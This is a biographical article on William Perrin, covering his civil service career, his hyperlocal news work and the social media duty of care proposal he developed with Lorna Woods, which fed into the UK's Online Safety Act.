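# William Perrin: civil servant, Carnegie UK trustee and online harms reformer

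## Civil service career: Ofcom, gambling, pubs and open data

William Perrin is a former British civil servant who, with the law professor Lorna Woods, proposed that Parliament place social media companies under a statutory duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Their proposal shaped the long debate that led to the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023. Perrin had previously spent about fifteen years in government and most of a decade running a business that supported local websites.

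The International Institute of Communications' *William Perrin*, a short profile on the site of a debating forum for the communications industry, has the fullest list of his government posts and is almost the only source for the early years. According to the profile, he was first asked to look at internet regulation in 1994. He then worked at the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) on a dispute between the satellite broadcaster BSkyB and the cable companies. The profile gives no detail, but the commercial problem in those years was that cable operators bought BSkyB's film and sports channels wholesale while competing with it for the same households, so BSkyB set one of their main costs.

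In 1997-98 Perrin was private secretary to the energy minister, a civil service post in the minister's private office that involves managing papers, sitting in on meetings and relaying decisions to the department. Perrin told Samarthya-Howard (2024), in *Technology companies can be regulated like every other thing on earth*, that he had risen from desk officer to Downing Street and had regulated oil, gas, gambling and pubs along the way, experience he later used to persuade officials that they could regulate technology companies too. The oil and gas work presumably dates from the energy post, where he would have seen regulation from the minister's office. According to the institute's profile, nearly all of his career involved regulation, "some of which was successful, some not".

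### Ofcom

His next job was to manage the communications white paper, which set out the government's policy before it put a bill to Parliament. The culture secretary, Chris Smith, presented *A New Future for Communications* to MPs on 12 December 2000, the day it was published, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 2000). He gave the same date in a written answer the following March (Hansard, 2001). The institute's profile is therefore slightly wrong to date the paper to 2001, though work on it probably did run into that year, since some 250 organisations and individuals had sent in responses by March.

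The white paper dealt with a mismatch between regulators and technology. Britain had five regulators for what was becoming one industry: the Independent Television Commission, the Radio Authority, the telecoms regulator Oftel, the Broadcasting Standards Commission and the Radiocommunications Agency, which managed the airwaves. Digital technology let the same programme travel by broadcast, cable or internet, and each route had its own rules. When the resulting bill was close to becoming law, a writer who had spent four years at the DTI wrote in Prospect magazine that when Channel 4 had to cut a film for television, it showed the uncut version on its website.

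Smith proposed a single Office of Communications (Ofcom) to cover both the networks and what they carried. The legal scholar Prosser (2001), in *Government Announces Fundamental Reform to Broadcasting and Telecommunications Regulation*, described the plan as a complete overhaul of the regulatory institutions and of much of the law they applied. All broadcasters would have to meet basic standards on content, impartial news and the protection of minors. Public service broadcasters would also have measurable quotas, such as those for regional and independent programmes, and would publish an annual statement of programme policy, with stronger powers in reserve if self-regulation failed. In telecoms, the heavier competition rules would apply only to companies with significant market power.

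Parliament enacted most of this in the Communications Act 2003, and Ofcom took over from the five regulators at the end of that year. Telecoms companies no longer needed individual licences but had to follow general conditions that Ofcom set. Broadcasters still needed a licence and had to obey a content code. Ofcom could fine both for breaches and shared competition powers with the Office of Fair Trading. Out-Law, a legal news service, said the bill's main principles were universal access to good services and deregulation to promote competition.

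The *Prospect* writer expected economic and cultural aims to still conflict inside Ofcom after the merger. Broadcasters would fear losing to economists who could point to hard numbers, and foreign companies to cultural objections that could be arbitrary. The government partly addressed this by setting up a board instead of a single regulator, with a separate board to advise on content. The writer also thought the consumer panel was weak and regretted that the BBC's governors kept most of their control over its content.

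The plan was much weaker on the internet. Smith told MPs that Ofcom would ensure the risk of harm, especially to children and vulnerable people, "is minimised in all electronic media". But the tools he named for the internet were public understanding of media and the use of rating and filtering systems, which left the work to users and parents. His statement included no obligation for websites to make themselves safer, a gap Perrin and Woods tried to fill many years later.

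It is hard to establish how much Perrin contributed to the creation of Ofcom. Carnegie UK's *William Perrin OBE* (2024) and the Indigo Trust's *William Perrin OBE* both call him "instrumental" in it, but he is a trustee of both bodies. The institute's more specific claim, that he managed the white paper, is easier to believe. Managing it was a substantial job. Two departments owned the paper jointly, and the Conservative spokesman, Peter Ainsworth, accused them of an "undignified turf war", which Smith flatly denied. Even by Smith's account, the team had to secure agreement between the departments and across government at every stage.

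### Downing Street, pubs and gambling

From 2001 to 2004 Perrin worked for Tony Blair at No 10. Biographies call him both a policy adviser and a private secretary because Blair merged his private office with his policy unit in June 2001. When an MP asked why the private secretaries had become policy advisers, Blair replied in Hansard (2001) that the merger would make his office more effective. A few days later, Blair explained in Hansard (2001) that Jeremy Heywood, his principal private secretary, led the new Policy Directorate. By April 2002 it had 27 policy advisers, according to Hansard (2003).

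A No 10 policy adviser covers a group of subjects for the prime minister and deals with the departments responsible for them. Advisers do not run those departments, but they can influence them. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, warns new ministers that a department not aligned with Downing Street officials may find it harder to get things done. Some No 10 advisers are political appointees called special advisers. Perrin is not in Hansard's list of special advisers for October 2001 or in the March 2003 list in Hansard (2003), which is consistent with his being a career official. The 2001 list includes Ed Richards, who also worked on media and telecoms for Blair and later became Ofcom's chief executive. Perrin was one of several people at the centre of government who worked on communications policy.

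His own brief, according to the institute's profile, covered communications, the modernising of rules for pubs, bars and clubs, and gambling.

The old law on pubs in England and Wales had two obvious faults. It set standard hours, so most pubs emptied at eleven o'clock whatever the local conditions, and it split licensing between magistrates, who licensed the sale of alcohol, and councils, who licensed music and dancing, often for the same building. The Licensing Act 2003 abolished the standard hours and made councils responsible for all of this licensing. It also set four objectives: preventing crime and disorder, public safety, preventing public nuisance, and protecting children from harm.

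Under the Act, a business applies for a premises licence and submits an operating schedule stating its proposed hours and the steps it will take to promote the four objectives. The operator, who knows the premises, therefore does much of the initial thinking about what is needed. A nightclub might offer door staff and cameras, which a village pub might not need. If nobody objects, the council grants the licence with conditions that match the schedule. If the police or residents object, it holds a hearing. The police or residents can also ask for a review later, for instance if the promised steps fail, and the council can then add conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it.

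The Home Office published its white paper on licensing in April 2000, before Perrin reached No 10, so he did not originate this reform. He was there while the bill was drafted and passed through Parliament, and an adviser with that brief would have handled the prime minister's interest in it. No parliamentary source records what he argued for.

Britain's main gambling statutes dated from the 1960s, before online casinos existed, and treated gambling as something to tolerate but not encourage. The Gambling Act 2005 replaced them in Great Britain with a system built on three objectives: keeping crime out of gambling, keeping it fair and open, and protecting children and other vulnerable people from harm or exploitation. The Act created a national regulator, the Gambling Commission, which issues operating licences to gambling companies and personal licences to many of their managers. Casinos,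 betting shops and bingo halls also need a premises licence from the local council. The Commission writes codes of practice, including binding provisions on social responsibility, and can fine companies or revoke their licences. The Act also created licences for remote gambling, which brought online operators based in Britain under the same regulator.

Casinos were the most disputed part of the bill. It provided for three sizes, the largest being "regional" casinos, and at first relied on licensing and planning controls to limit their number. MPs doubted that those controls would be enough. In November 2004 the sports minister, Richard Caborn, told the committee examining the bill that the government would amend it, and the amendment capped the number of regional casinos (Information Rights Tribunal, 2010). Parliament was willing to accept case-by-case judgement for most gambling premises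 but wanted a fixed limit on the largest casinos.

Perrin's link to the Act is again inferred from the dates and subjects in his profiles. His time at No 10 overlapped with the preparation of the bill, but he had left before Parliament passed it in April 2005.

### Open data

Perrin's last known government post was in the Cabinet Office's Delivery and Transformation Group. The Indigo Trust credits him with "kicking off the UK government's interest in open data in 2007", meaning official information that anyone may reuse. Carnegie UK makes the same claim, and the RSA's *William Perrin* repeats the Trust's text almost word for word, so the three pages are effectively one source.

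After a government seminar in February 2007, the Cabinet Office minister, Hilary Armstrong, commissioned a rapid outside review from Tom Steinberg, director of the civic website group mySociety, and Ed Mayo, chief executive of the National Consumer Council. Their report, *The Power of Information*, argued that the state held information that citizens could put to good use. It cited Los Angeles, where publishing restaurants' hygiene scores accompanied a 13.3 per cent fall in foodborne illness, while the rest of California saw a 3.2 per cent rise. It also cited sites such as Netmums, a parenting forum with 275,000 registered users, which were already doing work that departments were about to duplicate.

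Their fifteen recommendations followed from those two observations. Departments should consult the people running existing sites before building their own, and civil servants should have clear rules for answering questions in online forums. The mapping agency, Ordnance Survey, should let people experiment with its data for non-commercial purposes, and there should be a web page where anyone could ask for a dataset. Ordnance Survey was a trading fund, a public body funded partly by its sales, which made the recommendation on price the hardest. Under it, raw information would be sold at marginal cost, which is close to nothing for a digital file, unless an independent economic study showed that this would harm the public.

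The government accepted all fifteen recommendations, according to Buckley Owen's *The development of UK government policy on citizens' access* (2011), and then set up a taskforce under the former MP Richard Allan. The Power of Information Taskforce (2009) made 25 further recommendations, including free basic mapping data and an online catalogue of public datasets. Progress was slow until Gordon Brown brought in Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, in June 2009. In January 2010 the government launched data.gov.uk with more than 2,500 datasets, according to Prospect's *Mash the state* (2010), and many Ordnance Survey datasets became free that April.

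Perrin is not among the taskforce's listed members, and neither the *Prospect* article nor Buckley Owen's summary of the most influential people mentions him. The only independent evidence is the review's appendix, which lists "William Perrin, Delivery and Transformation Group" as one of six people on its steering group and shows that a colleague from the same group served in its secretariat. He was therefore involved from the start and in a position to get the project commissioned and to guide it, which is consistent with his having set it off but does not prove it. The claim is also too broad, because Buckley Owen traces earlier official interest in the reuse of public information through simpler copyright licences after 2000, European rules that took effect in 2005 and a study by the Office of Fair Trading in 2006. The push to treat ordinary web users and volunteer programmers as the people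 the data was for began in 2007.

The review described websites that promoted anorexia as a choice, and cited a Stanford University study which found that 61 per cent of visitors took weight-loss and purging techniques from them. But its strategy for protecting the public was to prepare citizens for plentiful and sometimes unreliable information, and it proposed no duties for the companies hosting such material. Large sites had prompted the review, such as MoneySavingExpert, a consumer finance site that reported more than 2.5 million users a month. Perrin ran a much smaller one, a neighbourhood website about King's Cross in London, while he worked in the Cabinet Office.

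## Local websites and Talk About Local

### The King's Cross site

Perrin started the King's Cross website in July 2006 to help residents coordinate efforts to improve the area. He gave that date in Online Journalism Blog's *Hyperlocal voices*, a 2010 interview that is the fullest account of the site. An email he sent on 22 July 2006 to the author of a book on campaigning, *ultra local environmental campaign using new media* (2006), supports this date, since he wrote that he had "recently branched out into a website". Tenor puts the launch in 2005 in *Hyperlocal News*, a report for the London School of Economics, but an email written at the time is better evidence.

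By then he had spent about four years trying to get the streets around his home cleaned up, as part of a loose network of residents and council officials. He was overwhelmed by reports, minutes and photographs of broken things, and the council had just created a residents' committee that would bring him more. He also kept meeting neighbours who were active in the area but didn't know what the others were doing, and a website gave them all one place to look.

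Perrin ran the site on Typepad, a cheap blogging service, though he avoided calling it a blog. He soon added email subscriptions because many people preferred them. Photographs showed what needed fixing, and he posted short videos of noise problems on YouTube, then a new service, so that officials could hear them. In 2010 he called video a "godsend" as evidence, but making and uploading a clip still took too long for regular use. A Facebook group attracted more than 200 members but added little.

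Perrin avoided public attacks on the council and the police. He needed their money and staff for years to come, and he expected them to stop cooperating if he criticised them in the press and ended up in what he called "the troublemaker box". He still found, "anecdotally", that public agencies solved a problem faster if he published it on the site while writing to them about it. A local councillor regularly commented on posts, offering to get things fixed.

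Two other residents, a retired media executive and an actor, soon joined him as regular writers, and 20 or more people sent in material. Nobody edited posts before publication. The regular writers set a firm, non-partisan tone, and by Perrin's account commenters followed it.

The results are impressive for a site of this size, but the evidence for them is Perrin's own account. He told Online Journalism Blog that the campaigners fought Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway tracks, over a planning application and won £1 million of local improvements. The money came through a Section 106 agreement, in which a developer accepts obligations to the local community in return for planning permission. The campaigners also persuaded Cemex, one of the world's largest concrete companies, to restructure a local plant. It is impossible to tell how much of this they could have won with leaflets and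 meetings. Perrin explained that community action in an area under redevelopment is mostly "an information game", which residents with a website could often play better than the council or the companies.

The site also covered dozens of planning and licensing cases, including pubs and sex shops. Perrin had dealt with pubs at No 10, but now he saw the subject from the side of residents, who could object to a licence only if they heard about the application in time.

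By 2010 the site had about 1,100 posts and 1,400 comments. Up to 200 people visited each day and about 250 read it by email. Perrin did not mind the small numbers, because he had no advertising to sell and wanted to reach people who were active locally. The site also became an archive, which he had not expected. It was the main source on long-running local disputes, and the British Library preserved a copy.

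Senior civil servants are supposed to stay out of public view, but Perrin was publishing under his own name about public bodies. He said his immediate managers and political superiors supported him strongly, but the Cabinet Office's propriety and ethics staff "were never very comfortable". This experience gave him reason to understand why the *Power of Information* review called for clear rules for civil servants online.

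In 2006 Perrin was enthusiastic about the large technology companies. He was astonished that their tools were free and worked reliably at such a scale. He thought search engines and cheap publishing let individuals do much of what pressure groups had done, and wrote in an email that nobody under 30 would need to invent such groups now. He did not mention harm from the services themselves in the email.

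### Talk About Local

In 2009 Perrin founded Talk About Local to help people elsewhere do what he had done in King's Cross. On its website, as quoted in Hedon Blog's *Talk About Local Un-Conference #TAL09* (2009), the organisation promised to give people "a powerful online voice" and to help them campaign on local issues. It taught people to set up and run hyperlocal websites, small sites about one neighbourhood, village or town. *What would you show from Birmingham to demonstrate how the web can* (2010), a post by Podnosh, a Birmingham company that ran its own social media sessions for voluntary groups, described Talk About Local as spreading those skills across the country and abroad.

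Some of Talk About Local's work was for public bodies. In 2010 it was helping Camden Council, one of the two councils that cover King's Cross, to plan websites for residents. The council wanted to encourage people to discuss local issues without necessarily controlling what they said, according to *Digital strategy why Camden Council is moving into hyperlocal websites* (2010), a post on a journalism trade site. The post also raised the possibility that local newspapers, many of which were starting their own hyperlocal networks, would resist these sites as they had resisted council-run papers. Talk About Local said its work ranged from consultancy for large international organisations to help for individuals, in a description preserved in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Talk About Local*. The consultancy presumably paid for some of the other work.

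The project soon changed direction, as Perrin and his colleagues travelled the country to encourage new sites and found a surprising number that already existed, often run by people who thought they were the only ones. On 3 October 2009 Talk About Local brought some of them together in Stoke-on-Trent for an "unconference", a meeting whose attendees decide what to discuss. About 100 people came, according to Tenor, and it became an annual event.

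One of them ran a site for Hedon, a small town in East Yorkshire. Hedon Blog's *Inspiration from Talk About Local #TAL09* (2009), written two days later, described losing a sense of isolation and joining "a mutual support network". The writer had also noticed that even a village site in Parwich had six volunteers, and went home planning to recruit more. Perrin later told Tenor that the real value of Talk About Local was in bringing such people together. He had meant to offer "a pat on the back, a group hug, a cup of tea" rather than build a formal organisation.

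Cardiff University's Centre for Community Journalism, founded in 2013, reached the same conclusion. It also began by encouraging new sites in places without local news, but stopped because working with people who had already started their own was more effective.

The network was also useful to researchers, because nobody else had a good list of who ran these sites. *Hyperlocal community news in the UK 2014* (2014), a survey of publishers, thanks Perrin and his colleagues Sarah Hartley and Michael Rawlins for access to their list and help with the questionnaire. Harte, who had also studied the sector for Ofcom, says in the doctoral thesis *An investigation into hyperlocal journalism in the UK* (2017) that Perrin's support opened many doors.

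Perrin told Tenor that he and his colleagues had found it "slightly crazy" when people in 2012 called hyperlocal sites the future of journalism. The sites could hold the authorities to account to some degree, he said, but with one or two tiny exceptions they would never have the money local newspapers used to have. He compared them to a craft product. A good site depends on detailed knowledge of one place, and the person who has it cannot simply start covering the next town as well. He was speaking with hindsight, and Talk About Local may have been more hopeful at the time. Harte cites one of its 2011 publications as an example of hyperlocal news being presented as a potential saviour of local journalism.

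Later research mostly supports his caution. Harte found that hyperlocal sites together produced a large number of stories, but that many of the sites were precarious because their owners worked for little or nothing and avoided the question of long-term funding. Perrin described a cycle in which many people start sites and many give up, leaving a core of very good ones, some of which struggle for money every year. He told Tenor that he would start on Instagram if he were trying to connect a neighbourhood today.

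### Regional news and local television

In early 2010 the Labour government appointed Perrin to a panel of six that would recommend who should run a new kind of regional television news. The government planned for "independently funded news consortia" to take over regional news from ITV, the main commercial broadcaster, in three pilot areas: Scotland, Wales and the Borders region of England. These groups of media companies would supply news for television, the internet, radio and newspapers. The money would come from a part of the BBC licence fee set aside for the switch to digital television.

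Richard Hooper, a former deputy chairman of Ofcom, led the panel. Perrin was the only member from volunteer websites. The others were a former newspaper editor, a former radio chief executive, a former deputy head of news at BBC Scotland and a former political editor of ITN, the company that makes ITV's national news. The panel had to judge the bids on value for money, innovation and their effect on the range of local media, according to Luft's *DCMS names panel to decide news consortia winners*. Most of the bidders were established companies. In England, for instance, the newspaper groups Johnston Press and Newsquest joined ITN to bid against a consortium that included the Press Association and Trinity Mirror.

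The government was due to sign contracts in May, the month Labour lost power. In a speech on 9 June, the new culture secretary, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled the pilots and moved the money to superfast broadband (DCMS, *Measures to boost local media*, 2010). Perrin's work on the panel therefore had no lasting effect on regional news. Hunt also said in the speech that he would look at ways to support new local television stations in towns and cities.

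Perrin opposed that plan. By November the BBC had agreed to back it with the equivalent of £25 million, and people from the media industry met at City University in London to debate it. Polis' *How local should TV go?* (2010), a London School of Economics blog post, paraphrases Perrin's view that the government was throwing public money at "a collection of dinosaurs" and hoping they would cobble something together. He asked whether the money should go to non-profit community news online.

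Many at the debate shared his doubts for commercial reasons. Claire Enders, an analyst who had advised the government on the idea, said that if local television were so obviously viable, it would already exist. An advertising executive said the market was moving away from local advertising, and an academic pointed out that most people's idea of "local" covers a much smaller area than a television station would. A government official replied that somebody had to hold local decision-makers to account and that the public wanted it. Polis sympathised with Perrin but thought grassroots sites would need links to larger media to have much impact.

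The sceptics were largely right about the stations' commercial prospects. DCMS's *Amplify* (2026), the current government's plan for local media, says the commercial local stations, which launched between 2013 and 2017, have struggled to build audiences and revenue. This does not show whether the same money would have achieved more if spent on websites.

### The Neighbourhood News evaluation

The Carnegie UK Trust, as Carnegie UK was then known, ran a small test of that question. In May 2013 it gave five local news projects £10,000 each under a scheme called Neighbourhood News, choosing them from nearly 80 applicants (Turvill, 2013, *Five UK hyperlocal news websites receive £10k funding from the Carnegie Trust*). Each project had to take part in an external evaluation, which the trust assigned to Talk About Local.

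The Brixton Blog in London planned to use its grant to train young people as reporters, according to the trade news report *Hyperlocals secure 'neighbourhood news' funding*. The editor of Your Thurrock in Essex used another grant to start a second site, Your Harlow. The other grants went to the Port Talbot Magnet in Wales, a cooperative founded by journalists; WHALE Arts in Edinburgh, which supported a site called the Digital Sentinel; and Cybermoor, a cooperative in rural Cumbria that also provided broadband.

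Small grants produced early results. Your Harlow published 850 stories and 90 videos in four months, and the Digital Sentinel arranged for residents to question the police and fire services on Twitter. But according to a trust article for the Centre for Community Journalism, jobs and family commitments limited what the teams could do, and they had trouble finding people who could sell advertising or manage the technology.

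The final evaluation, from late 2014, concluded that the projects gave good value for money, covered important local issues and helped bring communities together. It advised other sites to study who visited them, use more than one platform and avoid overloading the person in charge. A second trust article for the Centre for Community Journalism reported progress towards financial independence, with the Digital Sentinel finding money for a community reporter and the Magnet making a small profit on its latest printed edition.

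The Magnet used its grant to start the printed paper, according to Cardiff University's *Cardiff aims to secure a future for local news* (2014), but it closed in 2016. Port Talbot, which once had five newspapers, then had no independent local journalism, the Magnet's co-founder Rachel Howells told Tenor.

The trust called the evaluation independent, but Talk About Local was not neutral about hyperlocal news, and Perrin was publicly arguing for more grants. He told HoldtheFrontPage, a news site for regional journalists, that the projects showed that "a small amount of money goes a long way" and that he had long been puzzled that grant-makers backed so few online ventures. The story counts and project accounts are useful evidence of what £10,000 can buy, but weaker evidence that such sites can survive once the money has gone.

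The report made 11 recommendations to government, regulators, funders and other news providers, starting from an imbalance in public support. Carnegie UK Trust valued public support for local media at about £250 million a year, none of which was available to hyperlocal sites. The trust's *Measurement Framework for Media Plurality* (2015), a submission to Ofcom, listed where the support went: BBC local radio, community radio, local television, a VAT exemption for newspapers, and the fees that public bodies pay to publish statutory notices about matters such as planning applications and road closures.

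The Carnegie UK Trust recommended letting councils spend part of their statutory advertising budgets on these sites. It also recommended that the BBC work more closely with the sites, for example by using their stories with credit and sharing training. The trust also wanted a large fund to give small grants to local news organisations in any medium. Perrin still favoured that approach when he spoke to Tenor a few years later. He said he had learned from the Carnegie work that funders should set loose criteria and otherwise treat a site as they would a charity.

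In comments on the trade site HoldtheFrontPage's *Government urged to back hyperlocal news sites* (2014), several readers objected to public money helping websites compete with newspapers that were still trying to survive. Another reader had earlier described an untrained publisher who had libelled several organisations and applied for grants, and asked how the trust would screen out people like him, a fair question about grants with loose conditions. Sambrook, a professor at Cardiff, which ran its own programme for such sites, was warmer. In *Local News and the Democratic Deficit*, he called the proposals realistic but thought the crucial problem was still how to make small volunteer sites pay for themselves.

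The government took up parts of this agenda much later. DCMS's 2026 plan includes a review of statutory notices and a £6 million fund for local news in its first year, partly reserved for places with no local outlet.

Perrin continued to work with the trust after the evaluation. In 2015 Talk About Local and the trust were rebuilding Openly Local, a public database of hyperlocal sites. *The future's bright but the future's local* (White, Pennycook and colleagues, 2017) is a journal article based on the evaluation, and its co-authors include Perrin, Hartley and two members of the trust's staff. Perrin had therefore worked with the trust's policy team for several years before the online harms campaign began, although this does not show how he became a trustee.

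## The duty of care proposal with Lorna Woods

### Origins

Perrin had marvelled in 2006 at the free tools technology companies gave him, but by 2017 he was angry with Facebook. He told Samarthya-Howard about a meeting he attended where children's charities described terrible things that had happened to children online. In his paraphrase, a young Facebook representative replied that such things just happened, that the charities would have to live with them, and that neither the company nor the government could do much. Perrin had spent years regulating other industries and did not believe this. He took the problem to Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex and a former solicitor in telecoms, media and technology. By his account, she found a method "in about a week".

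Perrin told this story seven years later, and nobody else has described the meeting. The timeline in *Online harm reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019), their fullest report, broadly supports his account, since it includes discussions with charities and advocacy groups in late 2017. It also shows that the two had worked on the subject in 2016, when they helped the MP Anna Turley with a private member's bill on malicious communications, prompted by the abuse of women in public life on social media. The University of Essex's *Tackling online harms* gives a different beginning, in which the pair scribbled the idea on the back of a sandwich packet while discussing how to regulate the internet better. It gives no date, so this may well have happened in the week Perrin described.

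In January 2018 Perrin and Woods offered to write a series of blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust without pay. The trust agreed, and later paid the university for some of Woods's time. Perrin was apparently not yet a trustee there, as his byline that spring listed three other charities. In the first post, *Can Society Rein in Social Media?*, published on 27 February, Perrin and Woods (2018) said only that the model would "most likely" centre on a duty of care. In *A proposal for harm reduction in social media*, Woods (2018) wrote that they had started because the market and self-regulation were not producing good results, and even Mark Zuckerberg had told the US Congress that he would welcome the right sort of regulation.

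Perrin has always credited Woods with the legal method. He describes his own part as taking it to officials, charities and companies, and reassuring civil servants who had never regulated anything. Both signed the proposals, so it isn't clear from the texts who drafted what. Perrin's version may be too modest, because some of the practical detail looks like the work of a former official. For example, he and Woods opposed creating a new regulator, arguing that Ofcom had opened three years after its white paper, which Perrin had managed, and had cost £120 million in 2018 prices.

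### A place, not a publisher

When Perrin and Woods began writing, most of the debate was about whether social networks were publishers or neutral carriers of other people's words. In *Harm Reduction In Social Media* (2018), they said this debate "goes nowhere". A publisher is responsible for every item it prints, but nobody can check every post on a large network. Calling the networks publishers also meant challenging the protection that European law gave to companies that merely hosted material, provided they removed illegal items quickly once they knew about them.

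In *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, Perrin and Woods (2018) compared a social network to "an office, bar, or theme park", places that a company owns and where many people do different things. The owner cannot control every visitor but does choose the layout, the rules and the number of staff. A network's owner makes similar choices about software, terms of service and moderation. Woods and Perrin later drew on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had argued in 1999 that computer code shapes behaviour online much as architecture does in a building. They concluded that whoever makes these choices should be responsible for the risks they could reasonably foresee.

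The comparison also had a legal advantage. The protection in the European directive covered a company's liability for the information it stored. Woods and Perrin argued that it did not cover rules about how the service itself worked, and pointed out that the directive's preamble allowed countries to impose duties of care on hosts. But the directive forbade any general obligation to monitor users, so their model could not depend on one.

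### What the proposal took from two older Acts

Under the ordinary law of negligence, a person who sues must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that was not too remote. This law is poorly suited to social media because courts are reluctant to count mental harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they seldom hold one party responsible for what another did. Parliament can settle such questions in advance by writing the duty into statute, as it has done for landowners and employers.

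| | Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 | Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 | Proposed duty, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Occupiers of premises | Employers | Operators of social media and many messaging services |
| Whom it protects | Visitors | Employees and, to a lesser extent, others affected by the business | Users and, to a lesser extent, others affected by the service |
| Standard | Reasonable care | What is reasonably practicable | What is reasonably practicable |
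| Harm | Injury and damage to property | Health and safety, plus welfare for employees | A broad list, including emotional harm |
| Enforcement | The visitor sues | A regulator, the Health and Safety Executive | A regulator, preferably Ofcom |

Perrin and Woods took from the 1957 Act the idea that a company owes a duty to people who come onto its property. The Act has no regulator and is only a few pages long, which encouraged them to think a bill of about thirty clauses might be enough for social media.

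Perrin and Woods took most of their regulatory model from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Act sets employers a general goal and leaves them to assess their own risks and choose their own precautions. A regulator can approve codes of practice, order improvements and, as a last resort, prosecute. The proposed duty used the Act's central phrase, requiring an operator to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that users were free from harm arising from the service's operation or use. Under health and safety law, an employer held to that standard need not take a further precaution if the burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, or guard against a danger that nobody knew about.

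### Services and harms

Woods and Perrin (2018) set out the first full draft of the proposal in *House of Lords Communications Committee Inquiry*, the evidence they submitted after Woods appeared before the committee in April. The proposal covered services with more than a million UK users that let people communicate with one another and showed their posts to the public or a large audience. Woods and Perrin named ten services likely to qualify, including Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Pinterest. They wanted the regulator to keep the official list, because a government that chose which networks to regulate could favour some opinions over others.

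Woods and Perrin dropped the size threshold in January 2019. People they had consulted pointed out that children could suffer terrible harm on small networks, and *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) noted that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. A small company would still have less to do, since what is reasonable depends on its resources as well as on the risk. The same revision added messaging services that allow large or public groups, some of which had become meeting places for criminals. It also extended protection to people who do not use a service, such as a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a network she has never joined. Woods and Perrin could not decide whether to include search engines and left them for later.

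Parliament would list the main kinds of harm and the regulator would fill in the detail. The 2018 list had six: threats, economic harm such as fraud, harm to national security, emotional harm, harm to young people, and harm to justice and democracy. Only some of these were already crimes. Emotional harm, for instance, included distress well below the level of psychiatric injury, such as that of one person abused by a crowd.

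Evidence that social media causes such harm was often incomplete. Companies change their software constantly, sometimes more than once a day, and outside researchers cannot see enough of the results to run long trials. Woods and Perrin therefore adopted a version of the precautionary principle that a group of British government risk specialists had published in 2002. It lets regulators act when they have good reason to believe something is harmful but scientists cannot yet be certain. Woods and Perrin presented this as an alternative to bans, since the activity can continue while the company manages the risk.

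### The regulator's cycle

Under the proposal, the regulator would run a "harm reduction cycle" modelled on pollution control. It would first consult on a template for measuring harm. Each company would use the template to survey its own service, normally by sampling, and publish the results as a baseline. The company would then publish a plan that separated immediate changes from slower ones and forecast their effect. Users, victims, charities and the regulator could comment on the plan. After a suitable interval, the company would measure harm again. If harm had fallen, the company would continue with a revised plan. If not, the regulator could ask for a better plan or decide that the company had breached its duty.

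Suppose a social network wants to add a button that forwards a post to every group a user belongs to. (The example is invented, but the steps come from the proposal.) Before the launch, the company has to consider who uses the service and what could go wrong. Crowds have attacked individuals on other networks, so it can foresee that people will use the button to spread abuse, and the risk is greater if many of its users are children. It could limit the number of groups, let people block messages from strangers and hire more staff to deal with complaints. These precautions are probably reasonable, but it probably wouldn't be reasonable to pay someone to read every forwarded post.

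The company launches the button with a limit of 50 groups. In its first survey, 40 in every 10,000 forwarded posts belong to a mass attack on one person. The company immediately cuts the limit to five, starts work on software that slows sudden bursts of messages to a single account, and forecasts that the figure will halve. If the figure in the next survey is 18, the regulator has little reason to intervene. If it is 41, the regulator can demand a new plan, then order the company to withdraw the button in its present form, and then fine it. The regulator never decides whether a particular post should have stayed up, although somebody has to decide which posts in the sample count as abuse.

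Fines could reach €20 million or 4 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, as in data protection law. The regulator could also make a company display details of its offence to all its users, or have its directors meet victims and listen to them. Woods and Perrin were unsure whether fines would be enough if a network ignored warnings about a dangerous feature and people then used it to provoke a fatal riot. They noted that directors can go to prison for serious health and safety offences, but were wary of criminal penalties where speech was involved. They thought that only "really compelling grounds" could justify blocking a large general network, because this would silence all its innocent users.

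In May 2018 Perrin and Woods said that people would have the right to sue a company under the new duty if they could show a systemic failing. By January 2019 they had removed that right, which was the largest change to enforcement. They argued that few people could afford such a case without legal aid, and that private claims would complicate the system for companies and courts. Leaving enforcement to a regulator also avoided the difficult question of whether a particular failing had caused a particular person's injury. People would keep their existing rights, such as the right to sue for defamation, and approved advocacy groups could bring a "super-complaint" if the regulator neglected a problem. The change made the proposal more coherent, but it left victims with no way to enforce the new duty themselves.

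### Graham Smith's objection

In *Online Safety Bill*, a submission to Parliament, Smith (2022) describes himself as a London solicitor and the main author of the textbook *Internet Law and Regulation*. In October 2018 he tested the comparison with physical places in a blog post, which Inforrm, a site about media law, republished. He found that it failed at the most important point, because the law makes occupiers protect visitors from injury and property damage but does not make them responsible for what visitors say to each other. A theme park, for example, has no duty to listen to its visitors' conversations.

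Smith accepted that an occupier must sometimes protect one visitor from another, but only in narrow circumstances. In one case he cited, football fans broke lumps of concrete off a crumbling terrace at Reading's ground and threw them, injuring a policeman. The court found against the club, which knew that violent fans were likely to come and had done nothing to repair the terrace after a similar incident four months earlier. In another, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The court accepted that the club had a duty of care but found no breach, because nothing had suggested the man would turn violent. Both cases involved physical injury. Employers have a wider duty that covers their employees' welfare, but Smith did not think a network's relationship with its users resembled employment.

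He also thought that speech was different in kind, because a knife wound is an objective fact while the effect of words depends on who reads them. A network would therefore have to predict the feelings of strangers. If the law set a low threshold for emotional harm, companies would suppress legitimate speech to stay safe. Smith cited a Supreme Court decision that allowed a man to publish a memoir of the abuse he had suffered as a child, despite the claim that it would cause his young son psychiatric harm. The judges recognised the public's interest in reading the memoir as well as the author's in telling his story. Letting people appeal when a network removes their posts does not help readers if the writer never appeals. Smith argued that precaution may be sensible with pollution, but that applying it to speech means restricting what people say before anyone has ruled on the merits.

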